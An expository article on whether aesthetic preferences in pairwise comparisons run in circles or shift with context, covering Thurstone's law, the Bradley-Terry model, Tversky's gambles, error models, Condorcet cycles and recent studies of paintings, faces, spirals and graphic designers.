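# Intransitivity and context effects in pairwise aesthetic comparisons

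## What does it mean for an aesthetic preference to be intransitive or to depend on context?

A pairwise comparison is a judgment of which of two works is better, more beautiful or better liked. Psychologists collect such judgments to measure taste, examiners to rank essays, and AI developers to train and rank language models. All of them combine many judgments into one ranking or set of scores, which works well only if the judgments are consistent with each other.

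A reader's preferences are intransitive if she prefers poem A to poem B and B to C, but prefers C to A. No ranking of the three poems fits all her answers. Her preferences depend on context, in the broad sense, if her choice between A and B changes with the other poems she has seen, the order in which she read the two, or the wording of the question.

### Why people compare works instead of scoring them

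Gustav Fechner, the German founder of psychophysics (the measurement of sensation), brought choice into the study of beauty. His *Vorschule der Aesthetik* of 1876 described a "method of choice", in which people are shown several simple shapes and asked which they find most pleasing. In his best-known trial, which used rectangles, people preferred those with proportions close to the golden section, a ratio of about 1.62 to 1. The method remained in use, but *Fechner’s Aesthetics Revisited*, which recreates the experiment with more naturalistic stimuli, mentions significant later evidence against the result.

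Fechner's participants chose from a whole set. In 1927 the Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, supplied a theory for pairs. His examples included handwriting specimens, children's drawings and school compositions. A judge who looks at a specimen forms some impression of its excellence, and the impression fluctuates from one occasion to the next. She prefers specimen 1 whenever her impression of it is the higher at that moment. The proportion of times that specimen 1 wins therefore shows how far apart the two typical impressions lie, relative to the size of the fluctuations:

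S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here S₁ and S₂ are the scale values of the two specimens, σ₁ and σ₂ are the spreads of the impressions, r is the correlation between their fluctuations, and x₁₂ is the number of standard deviations on the normal curve that corresponds to the proportion of wins. With equal spreads and r = 0, a specimen that wins 84% of the time (x₁₂ = 1) has a scale value about 1.41 spreads higher than the other's.

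Thurstone called the scale "at best an artificial construct". He recognized that an unusually good specimen might lower a judge's impression of the one beside it, but he thought the effect was slight for complex things such as handwriting. He was willing to extend the law from one judge to a group, as long as prejudices for or against particular features did not divide the group.

Choosing between two items demands less than scoring them. As Kattner and Gast (2022) note in *Scaling preferences using probabilistic choice models*, a person who gives a rating has to gauge how much she likes something and convert that into a number, and the researcher has to assume that the numbers mean what they appear to mean. A choice requires neither the conversion nor the assumption. People also commonly report that comparing feels easier than scoring, which is plausible but doesn't show that comparing is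 more accurate. Kattner and Gast asked 145 people to rate 20 abstract paintings from −10 to +10, to choose between the paintings in all 190 possible pairs, and then to rate them again. The mean rating rose from −0.32 to 0.56 in a session that took about twelve minutes, perhaps because people liked the paintings more as they became familiar.

### Transitivity, with and without chance

Preferences are transitive if anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Tversky (1969) explained in *Intransitivity of Preferences* that the works in a finite set can be numbered so that the preferred work always has the higher number if and only if the preferences are transitive. When a person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, the three works form a circular triad. Some circular triads come from guessing alone. Three choices have eight possible outcomes, two of which are circular, so a person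 who chose by tossing a coin would produce a circular triad a quarter of the time. Twenty paintings contain 1,140 triads, of which 285 would be circular on average if every choice were a coin toss.

People who face the same pair repeatedly do not always choose the same way. Tversky therefore defined a person as preferring x to y if she chooses x more than half the time. Transitivity then becomes a condition on choice probabilities, called stochastic transitivity, which has three versions that differ in strength.

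Three poems will serve as an example throughout. Readers prefer A to B with probability 0.8, B to C with probability 0.6, and C to A with probability 0.7. The figures could describe one reader who answers many times or a crowd whose members answer once each; the definitions are the same for both. Since A beats B and B beats C more than half the time, each form of stochastic transitivity sets a floor under the probability that A beats C:

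| Form of stochastic transitivity | P(A over C) must be at least | Floor for the three poems |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | one half | 0.5 |
| Moderate | the smaller of P(A over B) and P(B over C) | 0.6 |
| Strong | the larger of P(A over B) and P(B over C) | 0.8 |

The actual probability that A beats C is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. The poems violate even the weak form, and so the other two as well. Starting from a different poem changes nothing, because all three majorities point the same way round the circle. (Some researchers, Kattner and Gast among them, write "greater than" for "at least". The version in the table matches *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, a study of how roundworms choose between odours.)

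The strong form fails easily, even when the person choosing is not confused. In *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, Birnbaum (2021) describes a traveller who is indifferent between trips to Paris and Rome. She always takes Rome plus one dollar over Rome alone, but she remains indifferent between Rome plus one dollar and Paris. The strong form would require her always to choose Rome plus one dollar. The same would happen if a poem with one misprint corrected were compared with an unrelated poem. The moderate form still holds in such cases, and He and Natenzon (2023) argue in *Moderate Utility* that cases where only the strong form fails are a robust class of phenomena, which is the reason for having a middle form.

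Kattner and Gast pooled the choices that 144 people made between paintings, after excluding one person whose answers looked random, and checked all 1,140 triads. The weak form of transitivity failed in 2 triads, the moderate form in 12 and the strong form in 206, or 18%. Sampling error inflates the last figure. With 144 answers per pair, an observed proportion near one half has a standard error of about four percentage points, and an error of that size is often enough to break the strong inequality among works of similar appeal.

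### The Bradley-Terry model

Most of the scoring methods in use rest on a stricter idea than transitivity. In the Bradley-Terry model each work i has one positive strength γᵢ, and

P(i over j) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

According to Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952. With scores uᵢ = log γᵢ the same formula reads

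P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(uᵢ − uⱼ)))

so that only the difference between the two scores counts. The model implies strong stochastic transitivity: if A scores above B and B above C, the gap from A to C is at least as wide as either of the smaller gaps.

The odds that i beats j are γᵢ to γⱼ, where each work's strength γ is the same in every pairing, whatever other works are being compared. Odds therefore multiply along a chain. If A beats B with probability 0.8 (odds of 4 to 1) and B beats C with probability 0.6 (odds of 3 to 2), the model requires A to beat C at odds of 6 to 1, a probability of about 0.86. For the three poems, the probability that A beats C is 0.3, so C usually beats A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, although a computer fitting the model will still return scores.

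A user of the model also assumes that adding or removing other options doesn't change the odds between two options. In Kattner and Gast's example, a person's preference for clementine over grapefruit must be the same whether the experimenter offers only citrus fruit or cheesecake as well. R. Duncan Luce made this assumption an axiom for choices from sets of any size. The standard objection concerns near-duplicates. Suppose a commuter splits her trips evenly between the car and a red bus, and the bus company adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. If she is indifferent between the buses, Luce's axiom implies that each option gets a third of her trips, but one would expect her to keep driving half the time. Two sonnets by the same poet on the same theme could split a vote in the same way.

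The model still has uses. Kattner and Gast found no significant departure from it for the paintings. It failed for a set of 20 faces until they allowed for the sex of the face as a separate consideration. Fang and colleagues note that AI training uses the same formula to convert people's choices between two answers from a language model into a reward function.

### Where an apparent circle can come from

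If an experimenter's data show A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, random error may be the whole explanation, because people misread, forget or press the wrong button. Birnbaum measures the error rate by asking the same question twice in one short session. If a person errs with probability e each time, her two answers disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), so 18% disagreement points to an error rate of 10%. At that rate on each of three pairs, a person with transitive preferences would still produce a circular triad about 9% of the time.

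The order of presentation can also make preferences circular. Suppose a reader likes three poems equally but leans towards whichever she reads first. If the experimenter always puts A before B, B before C and C before A, she will choose A over B, B over C and C over A purely because of the order. This is an order effect, a change in preference caused by which work comes first, which is on the left, or where a work falls in a sequence. Randomising the positions, as Kattner and Gast did, keeps this effect from systematically favouring one work. A context effect is a change in the preference between two works caused by other works shown before or beside them. A framing effect is a change caused by the wording of the question, the type of response requested, or the information given about a work.

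One person's preferences can also form real cycles, and Tversky described a sensible-looking rule that produces them. An employer cares most about intelligence but does not trust small differences in test scores, so she picks the more intelligent of two applicants if the gap exceeds one point and otherwise the more experienced. If applicant x scores 2 on intelligence and 6 on experience, y scores 3 and 4, and z scores 4 and 2, she chooses x over y and y over z on experience, but z over x on intelligence. She has applied her rule without error and would make the same choices again.

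A fourth possibility is a mixture of consistent rankings. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives the example of an adviser who chooses the alumni centre over the library two thirds of the time, the library over the coffee shop two thirds of the time, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre two thirds of the time. She always picks whichever is nearest, and she teaches in a different building on each of three days. Her ranking is transitive every day, but the totals across the three days are cyclic. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* points out that mixed motives can have the same result. For example, a reader might judge by sound in one mood and by sense in another. The same totals could also come from three people with one ranking each, in which case every person is consistent but the majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle.

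Any one ranking of three poems can agree with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so in a mixture of rankings, whether of moods or of people, the probabilities of the three statements cannot add up to more than 2. The adviser's probabilities add up to exactly 2, but the poems' add up to 2.1, which consistent rankings alone cannot produce. Random errors don't explain the excess either, if they are equally likely in both directions on each pair and happen less than half the time. Such errors pull every proportion towards one half, so the proportions without error would have to be even higher. If the poems' figures are exact probabilities, they require a real cycle, an effect of presentation, or errors that favour one side. If they are only 8, 6 and 7 answers out of ten, they are very weak evidence against a mixture of consistent rankings.

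Researchers disagree about how much they can infer from such sums. Regenwetter and colleagues contrast the first adviser with a second, who chooses A over B and B over C 90% of the time each but C over A 30% of the time. These figures satisfy weak stochastic transitivity but sum to 2.1, and they conclude that only the second adviser's rationality is in doubt. Birnbaum gets the same figures from one fixed, transitive ranking with an error rate of 10% on two of the pairs and 30% on the third. He also constructs the reverse case, in which two thirds of a person's preference patterns are circles but the proportions pass both tests. He concludes that we cannot tell from proportions alone whether preferences are transitive, which seems right. We also need the pattern of each person's answers, including answers to repeated comparisons.

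Regenwetter and colleagues tested data from many earlier studies against the mixture limit and found no more violations than chance would produce. Birnbaum presented each choice 60 times and found significant evidence that 7 of 22 people had intransitive patterns at least part of the time. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, use response times. People choose more slowly and make more errors when they like two options almost equally, so a circle made up entirely of fast choices is hard to attribute to error. In two existing data sets, 54% and 90% of the apparent violations of weak stochastic transitivity were of this kind. All three papers deal largely or wholly with choices between gambles, so their methods are more relevant to works of art than their findings.

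### Recovering a judgment or manufacturing one

An underlying judgment is an evaluation that exists before anyone asks about it and that different fair procedures would all reveal. A fair procedure treats the works alike, for instance by giving each the same chance of coming first. If a reader has such a judgment, choices, ratings, a sort and a tournament should all produce the same ranking, apart from error. If the method creates the judgment, the ranking should change with the order of presentation, the selection of works or the question. Repeating the same procedure would not distinguish the two cases, because a procedure with a consistent bias will reproduce its own result.

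Kattner and Gast's experiment offers some evidence that ratings and choices agree. The mean ratings were a smooth logarithmic function of the scores derived from choices, and the same paintings came first and last under both methods. But these are group averages, and the same people gave both kinds of answer within minutes.

A reader might give 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7 for the three pairs of poems this month and again next month, under any fair presentation. She would then have a preference within each pair before being asked, and the method would recover it. But she would have no ranking of all three poems, so the procedure would have created any ranking it produced.

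## Do one person's aesthetic comparisons run in circles, and why would they?

Researchers have got people to choose in circles by carefully selecting the options, which were mostly gambles. Circles are much rarer with pictures. In an experiment with abstract paintings, about 3% of each person's triads were circular, and a modest rate of error could account for all of them.

### Rules that lead to circles

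The employer who decides on experience when the gap in intelligence is small is following what Tversky called a lexicographic semiorder. "Lexicographic" means that one attribute takes priority, as the first letter of a word does in a dictionary. "Semiorder" means that differences on that attribute count only above some threshold.

With more than three options, the rule can produce many circles. Suppose a judge at an art show marks five paintings for composition and colour. She cares more about composition but doesn't trust small differences in her marks, so she picks the painting with the higher composition mark if the gap is three points or more, and otherwise the one with the higher colour mark.

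| Painting | Composition | Colour | Beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 5 | Q and R |
| Q | 2 | 4 | R and S |
| R | 3 | 3 | S and T |
| S | 4 | 2 | T and P |
| T | 5 | 1 | P and Q |

Each painting beats two others and loses to two, so counting wins gives a five-way tie. Five of the ten triads are circular, the most possible with five works. The circles arise only because the better composed paintings have the worse colour. If the better composed paintings also had the better colour, her rule would rank all five without circles.

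Kenneth May proposed a different rule in 1954, in connection with an experiment in which students chose between hypothetical marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. A person who can't weigh one attribute against another may prefer whichever option is better on more of them. This rule can produce a cycle. If a critic ranks three songs, from best to worst, ABC for melody, BCA for lyrics and CAB for arrangement, then A beats B on melody and arrangement, B beats C on melody and lyrics, and C beats A on lyrics and arrangement. One person's preferences then form a Condorcet cycle, with three attributes in place of three voters.

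May's rule doesn't account for the size of the differences, so song A beats song B even if its melody and arrangement are barely better and its lyrics are far worse. A critic who added up marks could not end up in a circle, because the totals would rank the songs. Tversky listed May's experiment among those that had found no significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity.

In 2015 Johannes Müller-Trede, Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argued that each pair is a context, so a reasonable person can choose in a circle. This is easiest to see when a judge doesn't know how to size up an attribute. Suppose a museum visitor compares lacquer bowls. She can mark them for form, and a guide has told her that more coats of lacquer are better, but she has no idea whether thirty extra coats is a lot. She therefore treats any difference in coats as an average one, worth three marks. Bowl A has 8 marks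 for form and 10 coats, B has 6 marks and 40 coats, and C has 4 marks and 70 coats. B beats A, because three marks for lacquer outweigh two for form, and C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C, because the 60-coat difference between them also counts for three marks, and A leads by four on form.

Once she has seen all three bowls, she knows that the coats run from 10 to 70, and she can give each bowl a score that doesn't depend on the bowl it is paired with. Circular choices of this kind should therefore become less common as a judge gets to know the whole set.

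One objection to this defence of the judge is that if "B beside A" and "B beside C" count as different objects, nobody can ever have circular preferences. *Intransitive Choices* (1996), which includes the context of a choice in its model, grants that redescribing the options might remove many violations of transitivity. But if every pair contains new objects, transitivity no longer rules out any pattern of choices, and nobody can infer a ranking of the three bowls from choices between two at a time.

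Philosophers and psychologists also disagree about whether circular preferences are a mistake. Bar-Hillel and Margalit, in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, list transparent situations in which a reflective person's choices might well be systematically intransitive. Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, argues that rationality requires transitivity only in some cases. Someone measuring taste can leave this question open and mainly needs to know whether the circles are stable, because repeated questions will not average out a stable circle.

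### Tversky's gambles and the argument over them

Tversky designed his experiment to produce circular preferences, not to measure how common they are. He offered Harvard students five gambles, a to e, in which the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. Students saw the prize as a number but the chance only as a black sector on a disc, so the chances in neighbouring gambles looked nearly equal. He expected some students to choose the larger prize between neighbouring gambles and the better odds between gambles that were far apart.

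Eighteen students came to a preliminary session, and Tversky kept the eight whose choices tended in the direction he expected. Over five weeks, each of them chose between the gambles in every pair 20 times. The first student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but also chose e over a 85% of the time. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, five of them significantly by Tversky's test. In an interview afterwards, another student described almost exactly the rule Tversky had in mind. When asked whether it might lead to intransitive choices, he said he did not think so but was not sure.

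Tversky tried three sets of gambles on 36 other students and found that the spacing mattered. Thirteen of them showed the circular pattern with the original gambles, six when the steps in probability were wider, and eight when the steps in prize money were narrower. For a second experiment, he invented ten college applicants whose emotional stability and social skills fell steadily as their intellectual ability rose. Few collections of art have such a regular trade-off, which is one reason to expect fewer circles among real works.

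Regenwetter and colleagues object to both the selection of students and the statistics. Weak stochastic transitivity is a set of inequalities, and when the best-fitting probabilities lie at the limit of what the inequalities allow, the usual chi-square test gives the wrong answer. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne corrected the test in 1985 and found that only one of Tversky's violations remained significant. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, trace the controversy to another flaw in Tversky's analysis, which did not allow each participant to have a different true order of preference.

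Regenwetter and colleagues then tested the eight students against a mixture of consistent rankings, and again only one violation was significant. With five gambles in the circle instead of three poems, the probabilities can add up to at most 4. The first student's, for example, add up to 4.1, but with 20 choices per pair, an excess of that size could easily be luck, and the full test gives p = 0.34.

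They also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using Tversky's gambles at 2007 prices and two new sets. Two of the 54 resulting data sets violated the mixture limit significantly, both from the same student. Of 107 group data sets from other researchers, including May's, 12 fell outside the limit, four of them significantly, which is no more than a test with a 5% false alarm rate would produce by chance. This is good evidence that most of the published data can be explained without circular preferences. It is weaker evidence that people don't have any, since Birnbaum showed that circular preferences can also satisfy the limit.

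Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, suspected that earlier researchers had rarely found circles because they had little theory to help them choose the gambles. They took their lead from a paradox that Steinhaus and Trybula described in 1959: three random quantities can form a circle in which each is more likely than not to exceed the next. A hundred students at the University of Warwick made every choice twice, with real money at stake. The most striking of the eleven sets contained these lotteries:

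- X paid £15 with probability 2/3 and £3 otherwise.
- Y paid £10 for certain.
- Z paid £27 with probability 1/3 and £5 otherwise.

The students preferred Y to X 71.5% of the time, Z to Y 64.5% of the time and X to Z 73% of the time. In 59% of cases, a student's three choices formed a circle, which was more than all six possible rankings combined. Across the ten sets that Butler and Pogrebna designed this way, 26.5% of triads were circular, compared with 6% in a control set of a more familiar kind. Most of the circles ran in the opposite direction to the one in the paradox, so although the paradox helped Butler and Pogrebna find lotteries that produce circles, it doesn't explain the choices.

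The 59% is above the most that random error can produce when people's real preferences are transitive, which is one half, though with only 100 students it isn't far above. That limit assumes that errors are independent and that nobody errs more than half the time on any pair. Someone who is certain of A over B and of B over C, but guesses between A and C, reaches the limit by choosing in a circle half the time. Butler and Pogrebna put the limit at 25%, but it depends on where the errors fall. For a person who draws a fresh ranking before each choice, the limit is one third. Butler and Pogrebna give 29.6% for this case, but their figure leaves out circles in the less common direction.

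People can have circular preferences, and with the right options circles can be the most common pattern. But Butler and Pogrebna chose those options carefully, and in a small pilot 19 of 27 people had already chosen in a circle among X, Y and Z. We shouldn't expect a rate near 59% from paintings that nobody selected to produce circles.

### Paintings, faces, photographs and spirals

Kattner and Gast counted the circular triads in each person's choices between 20 abstract paintings. There is a shortcut for doing this. In a transitive triad exactly one work beats both of the others, and in a circular triad none does. A work with w wins beats both of the others in w(w − 1)/2 triads. For n works, therefore,

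circular triads = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ wᵢ(wᵢ − 1)/2

With 20 paintings, the first term is 1,140. The sum is smallest, at 810, when the paintings share the 190 wins as evenly as possible, ten with 9 wins and ten with 10. The maximum is therefore 330 circular triads. Pure guessing produces an average of 285, fairly close to that maximum.

The 145 participants averaged 39 circular triads each, or 3.4% of all triads. The Bradley-Terry model fit their pooled choices well (p = 0.63, where a low value would indicate a misfit), but we can infer little about individuals from that. If one person's circles involve the blue paintings and another's involve the red ones, the circles will largely cancel out in the totals.

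Everyone had rated all 20 paintings before the comparisons began, so they already knew how much the paintings varied. If Müller-Trede, Sher and McKenzie are right about context, this knowledge would have prevented some circular preferences. The experiment is therefore a weak test of their argument.

In a second experiment, 197 people compared 20 photographs of young adults' faces, ten male and ten female, and about half of them rated the faces beforehand. They averaged 53.2 circular triads each, or 4.7% of all triads. The Bradley-Terry model could not fit these choices (p = 0.003), but Kattner and Gast got an acceptable fit (p = 0.08) from elimination by aspects, a more flexible model of Tversky's.

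In this model a person picks one feature at a time, with a probability proportional to its weight for her, and rejects every option that lacks it. She continues until one option is left. A feature that both works share can't separate them, so in a pair only the unshared features matter:

P(a over b) = (weight of a's unshared features) / (weight of both works' unshared features)

Suppose a visitor to a gallery gives a weight of 4 to the presence of a human figure. Portrait Q has other features worth 4, portrait R has other features worth 1, and a landscape has features worth 12. She prefers the landscape to Q with probability 12/20, or 0.6. Both portraits contain a figure, so it doesn't affect her choice between them, and she prefers Q to R with probability 4/5, or 0.8. She prefers the landscape to R with probability 12/17, or about 0.71. Strong stochastic transitivity requires this last probability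 to be at least 0.8, so no Bradley-Terry scores can fit her choices. But the moderate form holds, as it always does in this model, and her majority choices rank the landscape first, Q second, and R third.

For the faces, the extra feature was gender. The failure of the Bradley-Terry model therefore isn't a sign of circular preferences, and the pooled choices violated weak stochastic transitivity in only two of 1,140 triads, as with the paintings. The Bradley-Terry model also fitted when Kattner and Gast analysed the women's and men's answers separately (p = 0.70 for each). Perhaps men and women liked somewhat different faces, and combining their answers caused the misfit. But a misfit is also harder to detect in smaller groups, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart.

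*Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* reports similar figures for photographs. People saw seven pictures in all 21 possible pairs and chose the one that gave them more positive feelings, which isn't quite the same as choosing the more beautiful one. When the pictures ranged from a lake to a boy with a gun, 2.8% of triads were circular in one group of people and none were in another. With a set of pictures closer in appeal, 4.4% were circular. The same researchers also tested mice on drinks. No triads were circular when the drinks differed greatly, but 31.8% were when the drinks were much alike, which is roughly what guessing would produce. Circular triads seem to become more common as options become harder to tell apart, which is consistent with error as the cause.

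Hübner and Goodarzi (2025), in *Individual preferences for certain types of spirals*, asked 80 people to compare three spirals: an Archimedean spiral, whose turns are evenly spaced; a logarithmic one, whose turns widen; and a golden spiral, which widens fastest. Only one person's choices formed a circle, compared with about 20 expected if everyone had guessed. Hübner and Goodarzi left this person out of their analysis. Each participant answered only three questions and had to write a reason for each answer, which may have made it easier to stay consistent.

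People gave different reasons for preferring a spiral depending on which one it was compared with. Those who preferred the golden spiral to the Archimedean one often called it minimalistic, but those who preferred it to the logarithmic one praised its elegance. People who preferred the logarithmic spiral found it less uniform than the Archimedean spiral, and more harmonious and symmetrical than the golden one. Almost nobody chose in a circle, even though these changing reasons seem to suggest that people judged each pair by a different standard. A change of reasons isn't enough to produce a circle, because someone who likes a moderate amount of widening would give opposite reasons in the two cases and still rank the spirals consistently.

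None of these studies used poems, music or anything else that takes time to read or hear. Such works have more attributes to trade off, and people may forget part of one while they take in the next, so both real circles and errors could be more common.

### How many circles could noise produce?

Suppose a person's true ranking is A, B, C, and she errs independently with probability e on each pair. She can end up in a circle in two ways. She may get only the pair A and C wrong, with probability e(1 − e)². Or she may get A and B wrong and B and C wrong, but A and C right, with probability e²(1 − e). Together,

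P(circle) = e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e)

At e = 1/2 this gives the 25% we expect from guessing. To produce 39 circular triads out of 1,140, e(1 − e) must be 0.034, which means an error rate of about 3.5%, or six or seven wrong answers in 190. For the faces, the corresponding rate is 4.9%. People who click through 190 pairs in a few minutes might well make more errors than that.

This calculation assumes that people are equally likely to err on every pair, which is surely false, since they err more on close calls. Regenwetter and colleagues point out how much this affects the count. If someone's choices among 102 shapes fit a single ranking except for one reversed pair, that reversal creates one circular triad when the two shapes are two places apart in the ranking and 100 when they are first and last.

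If a person tossed a coin whenever two of the 20 paintings were within three places of each other in her ranking, and never erred otherwise, she would guess on 54 pairs and get about 27 wrong, an error rate of 14%. She would produce only 36 circular triads on average, compared with about 139 if the same error rate applied to every pair, because confusing near neighbours creates few circles. The 39 circles in the experiment could therefore come from a 3.5% error rate spread evenly or from one about four times as high concentrated on closely ranked pairs.

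Other departures from the assumption could push the count up. Some people may click carelessly, and a lapse on an easy pair creates many circles. A person's ranking might also change as the paintings become familiar. She may also favour one side of the screen, so her errors on different pairs aren't independent. The formula also doesn't prove that error caused any particular circle. *Do intransitive choices reflect genuinely context-dependent preferences?* considers whether people err more when options are close in value, but uses data from risky choices to argue that such errors don't explain the circles in those choices.

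Kattner and Gast showed each pair of paintings only once, so we can't tell which of the 39 circles would recur if the comparisons were repeated. To find out, one would have to repeat every pair, as Birnbaum does, with other pairs in between and the sides switched, and then check whether the same circles recur more often than the error rates predict.

Butler and Pogrebna's lottery experiment illustrates such a check. Students changed their answer on 31.9% of the repeated choices. If every choice had the same error probability e, this share would be 2e(1 − e), twice the expected share of circular triads. Errors alone should therefore have made about 16% of triads circular, but 26.5% were. The repeated circles are stronger evidence, because errors alone should have produced the same circle both times in about 17 of 1,000 cases, and Butler and Pogrebna found 117. Carelessness should also have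 produced more circles among the students who changed their answers most, but the half who changed least averaged 6.2 out of a possible 20, compared with 4.6 for the rest.

The same test would work for the three poems. If a reader answers each question independently, with probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7, her answers will form a circle 36% of the time. Someone who tosses a coin for each answer will get a circle 25% of the time, so a single round would hardly distinguish the two. Over two rounds, the reader would produce the same circle both times with probability 11%, and the coin-tosser with probability 3%, but it would still take many rounds to be sure which of them was answering.

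One person comparing 20 paintings produces far more triads, so the difference would be easier to see. If all 39 circles came from a constant 3.5% error rate, only about one should recur in the same form when the person answers all 190 questions again. If they came from guesses between close neighbours, as in the example above, about seven should recur. If they were real preferences, most would recur.

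## Can a group's taste be cyclic when no member's taste is?

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described in 1785 how majority votes can go in a circle even if every voter has a consistent ranking. Three critics and three poems are enough to produce a Condorcet cycle:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic 1 | A | B | C |
| Critic 2 | B | C | A |
| Critic 3 | C | A | B |

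Critics 1 and 3 prefer poem A to poem B, critics 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and critics 2 and 3 prefer C to A. A different pair of critics makes up each majority, so the group's preferences can form a cycle even though no critic's do. Adding up places gives a three-way tie, because each poem comes first once, second once and third once.

The probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7 for the three poems could not come from a crowd of this kind, because they add up to more than 2. Lowering the 0.7 to 0.6 makes them possible. If 40% of readers rank the poems ABC, 40% rank them CAB and 20% rank them BCA, then 80% prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A.

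If three critics each ranked three poems at random, their majority preferences would form a Condorcet cycle one time in 18. The chance rises with the number of works and depends heavily on how people's tastes are related.

### When can scores represent a group's preferences?

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, answer this question for language models, which developers often train with a single score for each response. The same mathematics applies to poems. Liu and colleagues require only that when a majority of any size prefers one work to another, the preferred work has the higher score.

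They prove that, if no pair is tied, such scores exist if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. In a cycle, each work would need a higher score than the next, so the first would need a higher score than itself. If there is no cycle, each work's score can be the number of others it beats. This is Tversky's condition for numbering works in order of preference, applied to majorities instead of one person.

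Checking every set of three works is enough to tell whether the group's preferences contain a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle, and if A beats C, then A, C and D form one. The same reasoning reduces any longer cycle to a cycle of three.

Liu and colleagues also prove that cycles become almost certain as the number of works grows, provided that people form their rankings in a particular way. Each person has a strict ranking and arrives at it independently of everyone else. In the simplest case, known as the impartial culture, every possible ranking is equally likely. In the more general case, each work i has a weight λᵢ, and a person builds her ranking by drawing works one at a time, with probabilities proportional to the weights of those that remain. The weights must stay within fixed bounds however many works there are.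 With three or more people and n works,

P(at least one cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁ exp(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants.

This result depends heavily on the bounds on the weights. If the best of a thousand poems can have at most ten times the weight of the worst, many must be nearly equal in appeal, and a small panel's majority preferences will form a cycle among some of them by chance. The result would not cover a collection in which the gap between best and worst kept widening as poems were added.

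In the general case, scores fit the preferences of the whole population perfectly, which weakens the conclusion Liu and colleagues draw from it that scores cannot accurately capture human preferences. A person who draws works in this way ranks i above j with probability λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ), because the other works she draws don't affect which of these two comes out first. This is the Bradley-Terry model. The cycles appear only because a panel is a small sample of the population. For a fixed set of works with different weights, they would disappear as the panel grew.

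Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman (2003) prove in *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles* that, with three options, a very large random sample from the impartial culture has a majority cycle 8.8% of the time. No other population produces cycles more often unless its own majorities are already cyclic. If the population's majorities are transitive and there are no ties, the chance of a cycle approaches zero as the sample grows.

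Small panels can form cycles much more often than this. Suppose slightly more than half of all critics rank three poems ABC, and the rest divide equally between CAB and BCA. The majority ranking among all critics is ABC. But a panel of five drawn at random from them would form a cycle about 29% of the time, compared with 7% for random rankings. Most such panels prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, but almost half prefer C to A.

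### How often do designers' majorities form a cycle?

Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *TASTE*, measured the rate for graphic design. They split ten professional designers into two panels of five. For each brief, such as one for a logo, flyer or poster, four AI image generators each made one image, giving six possible pairs. A designer saw two images at a time, without knowing which generators had made them, and chose one.

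One panel judged overall preference, mood, visual hierarchy, colour harmony and typography. The other judged overall preference and how well the colours, the layout and the text matched the brief. Each of the nine criteria had its own 80 prompts.

For comparison, Zhu and colleagues drew random sets of four items and five people from three larger datasets: rankings of sushi, star ratings of films, and HPSv2, in which people ranked photo-style AI images. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two people put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

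| Judgments | Average τ | Pairs on which two people agree | Sets of four with a majority cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers (range over nine criteria) | 0.10 to 0.22 | 55% to 61% | 6% to 15% |
| Sushi | 0.14 | 57% | 11% |
| Films | 0.22 | 61% | 15% |
| Photo-style images (HPSv2) | 0.30 | 65% | 6% |
| Random rankings | 0 | 50% | 21% |

Across all nine criteria, the designers' majority preferences were cyclic on 84 of 720 prompts, compared with about 152 expected from random rankings. When each criterion was considered separately, the rate was significantly below random for four of them. The designers' tastes were clearly similar, but only slightly, as two designers would agree on about 58 of every 100 pairs.

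Almost half of all pairs (47%) split the panel three to two, so one designer could have reversed the result by switching sides. The average majority was 74% of the panel. Random raters would produce an average majority of 68.75%, not the 62.5% given in Zhu and colleagues' table, which is the chance of a three-to-two split. The designers were therefore closer to random than they appear in the table.

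The comparison figures also need to be interpreted carefully. For HPSv2, Zhu and colleagues kept only the four strongest of nine generators, because the weaker ones would have made agreement too easy. When someone gives two films the same number of stars, their order in her ranking depends on how ties were broken. Still, people agreed more about films than about sushi and also produced more cycles, which suggests that the cycle rate doesn't simply measure agreement.

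### Does a low cycle rate rule out opposing camps?

Zhu and colleagues argue that cycles would be rarer than chance if the designers shared a weak ranking with individual differences, and more common than chance if they were split into factions with unrelated tastes. No criterion had more cycles than chance, so they conclude that the designers were not split into such factions.

A group can be sharply divided without its majority preferences forming a cycle. Suppose three designers on a panel of five rank the images ABCD and the other two rank them DCBA. The three win every vote, so the majority ranking is ABCD, with no cycle. *Diversity, Agreement, and Polarization in Elections* (2023) treats an even division between a ranking and its reverse as perfect polarization, and three against two is the closest a panel of five can get to that. Two camps that each agree internally can't produce a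 cycle in a panel of five, whatever their rankings are, because one camp always has a majority.

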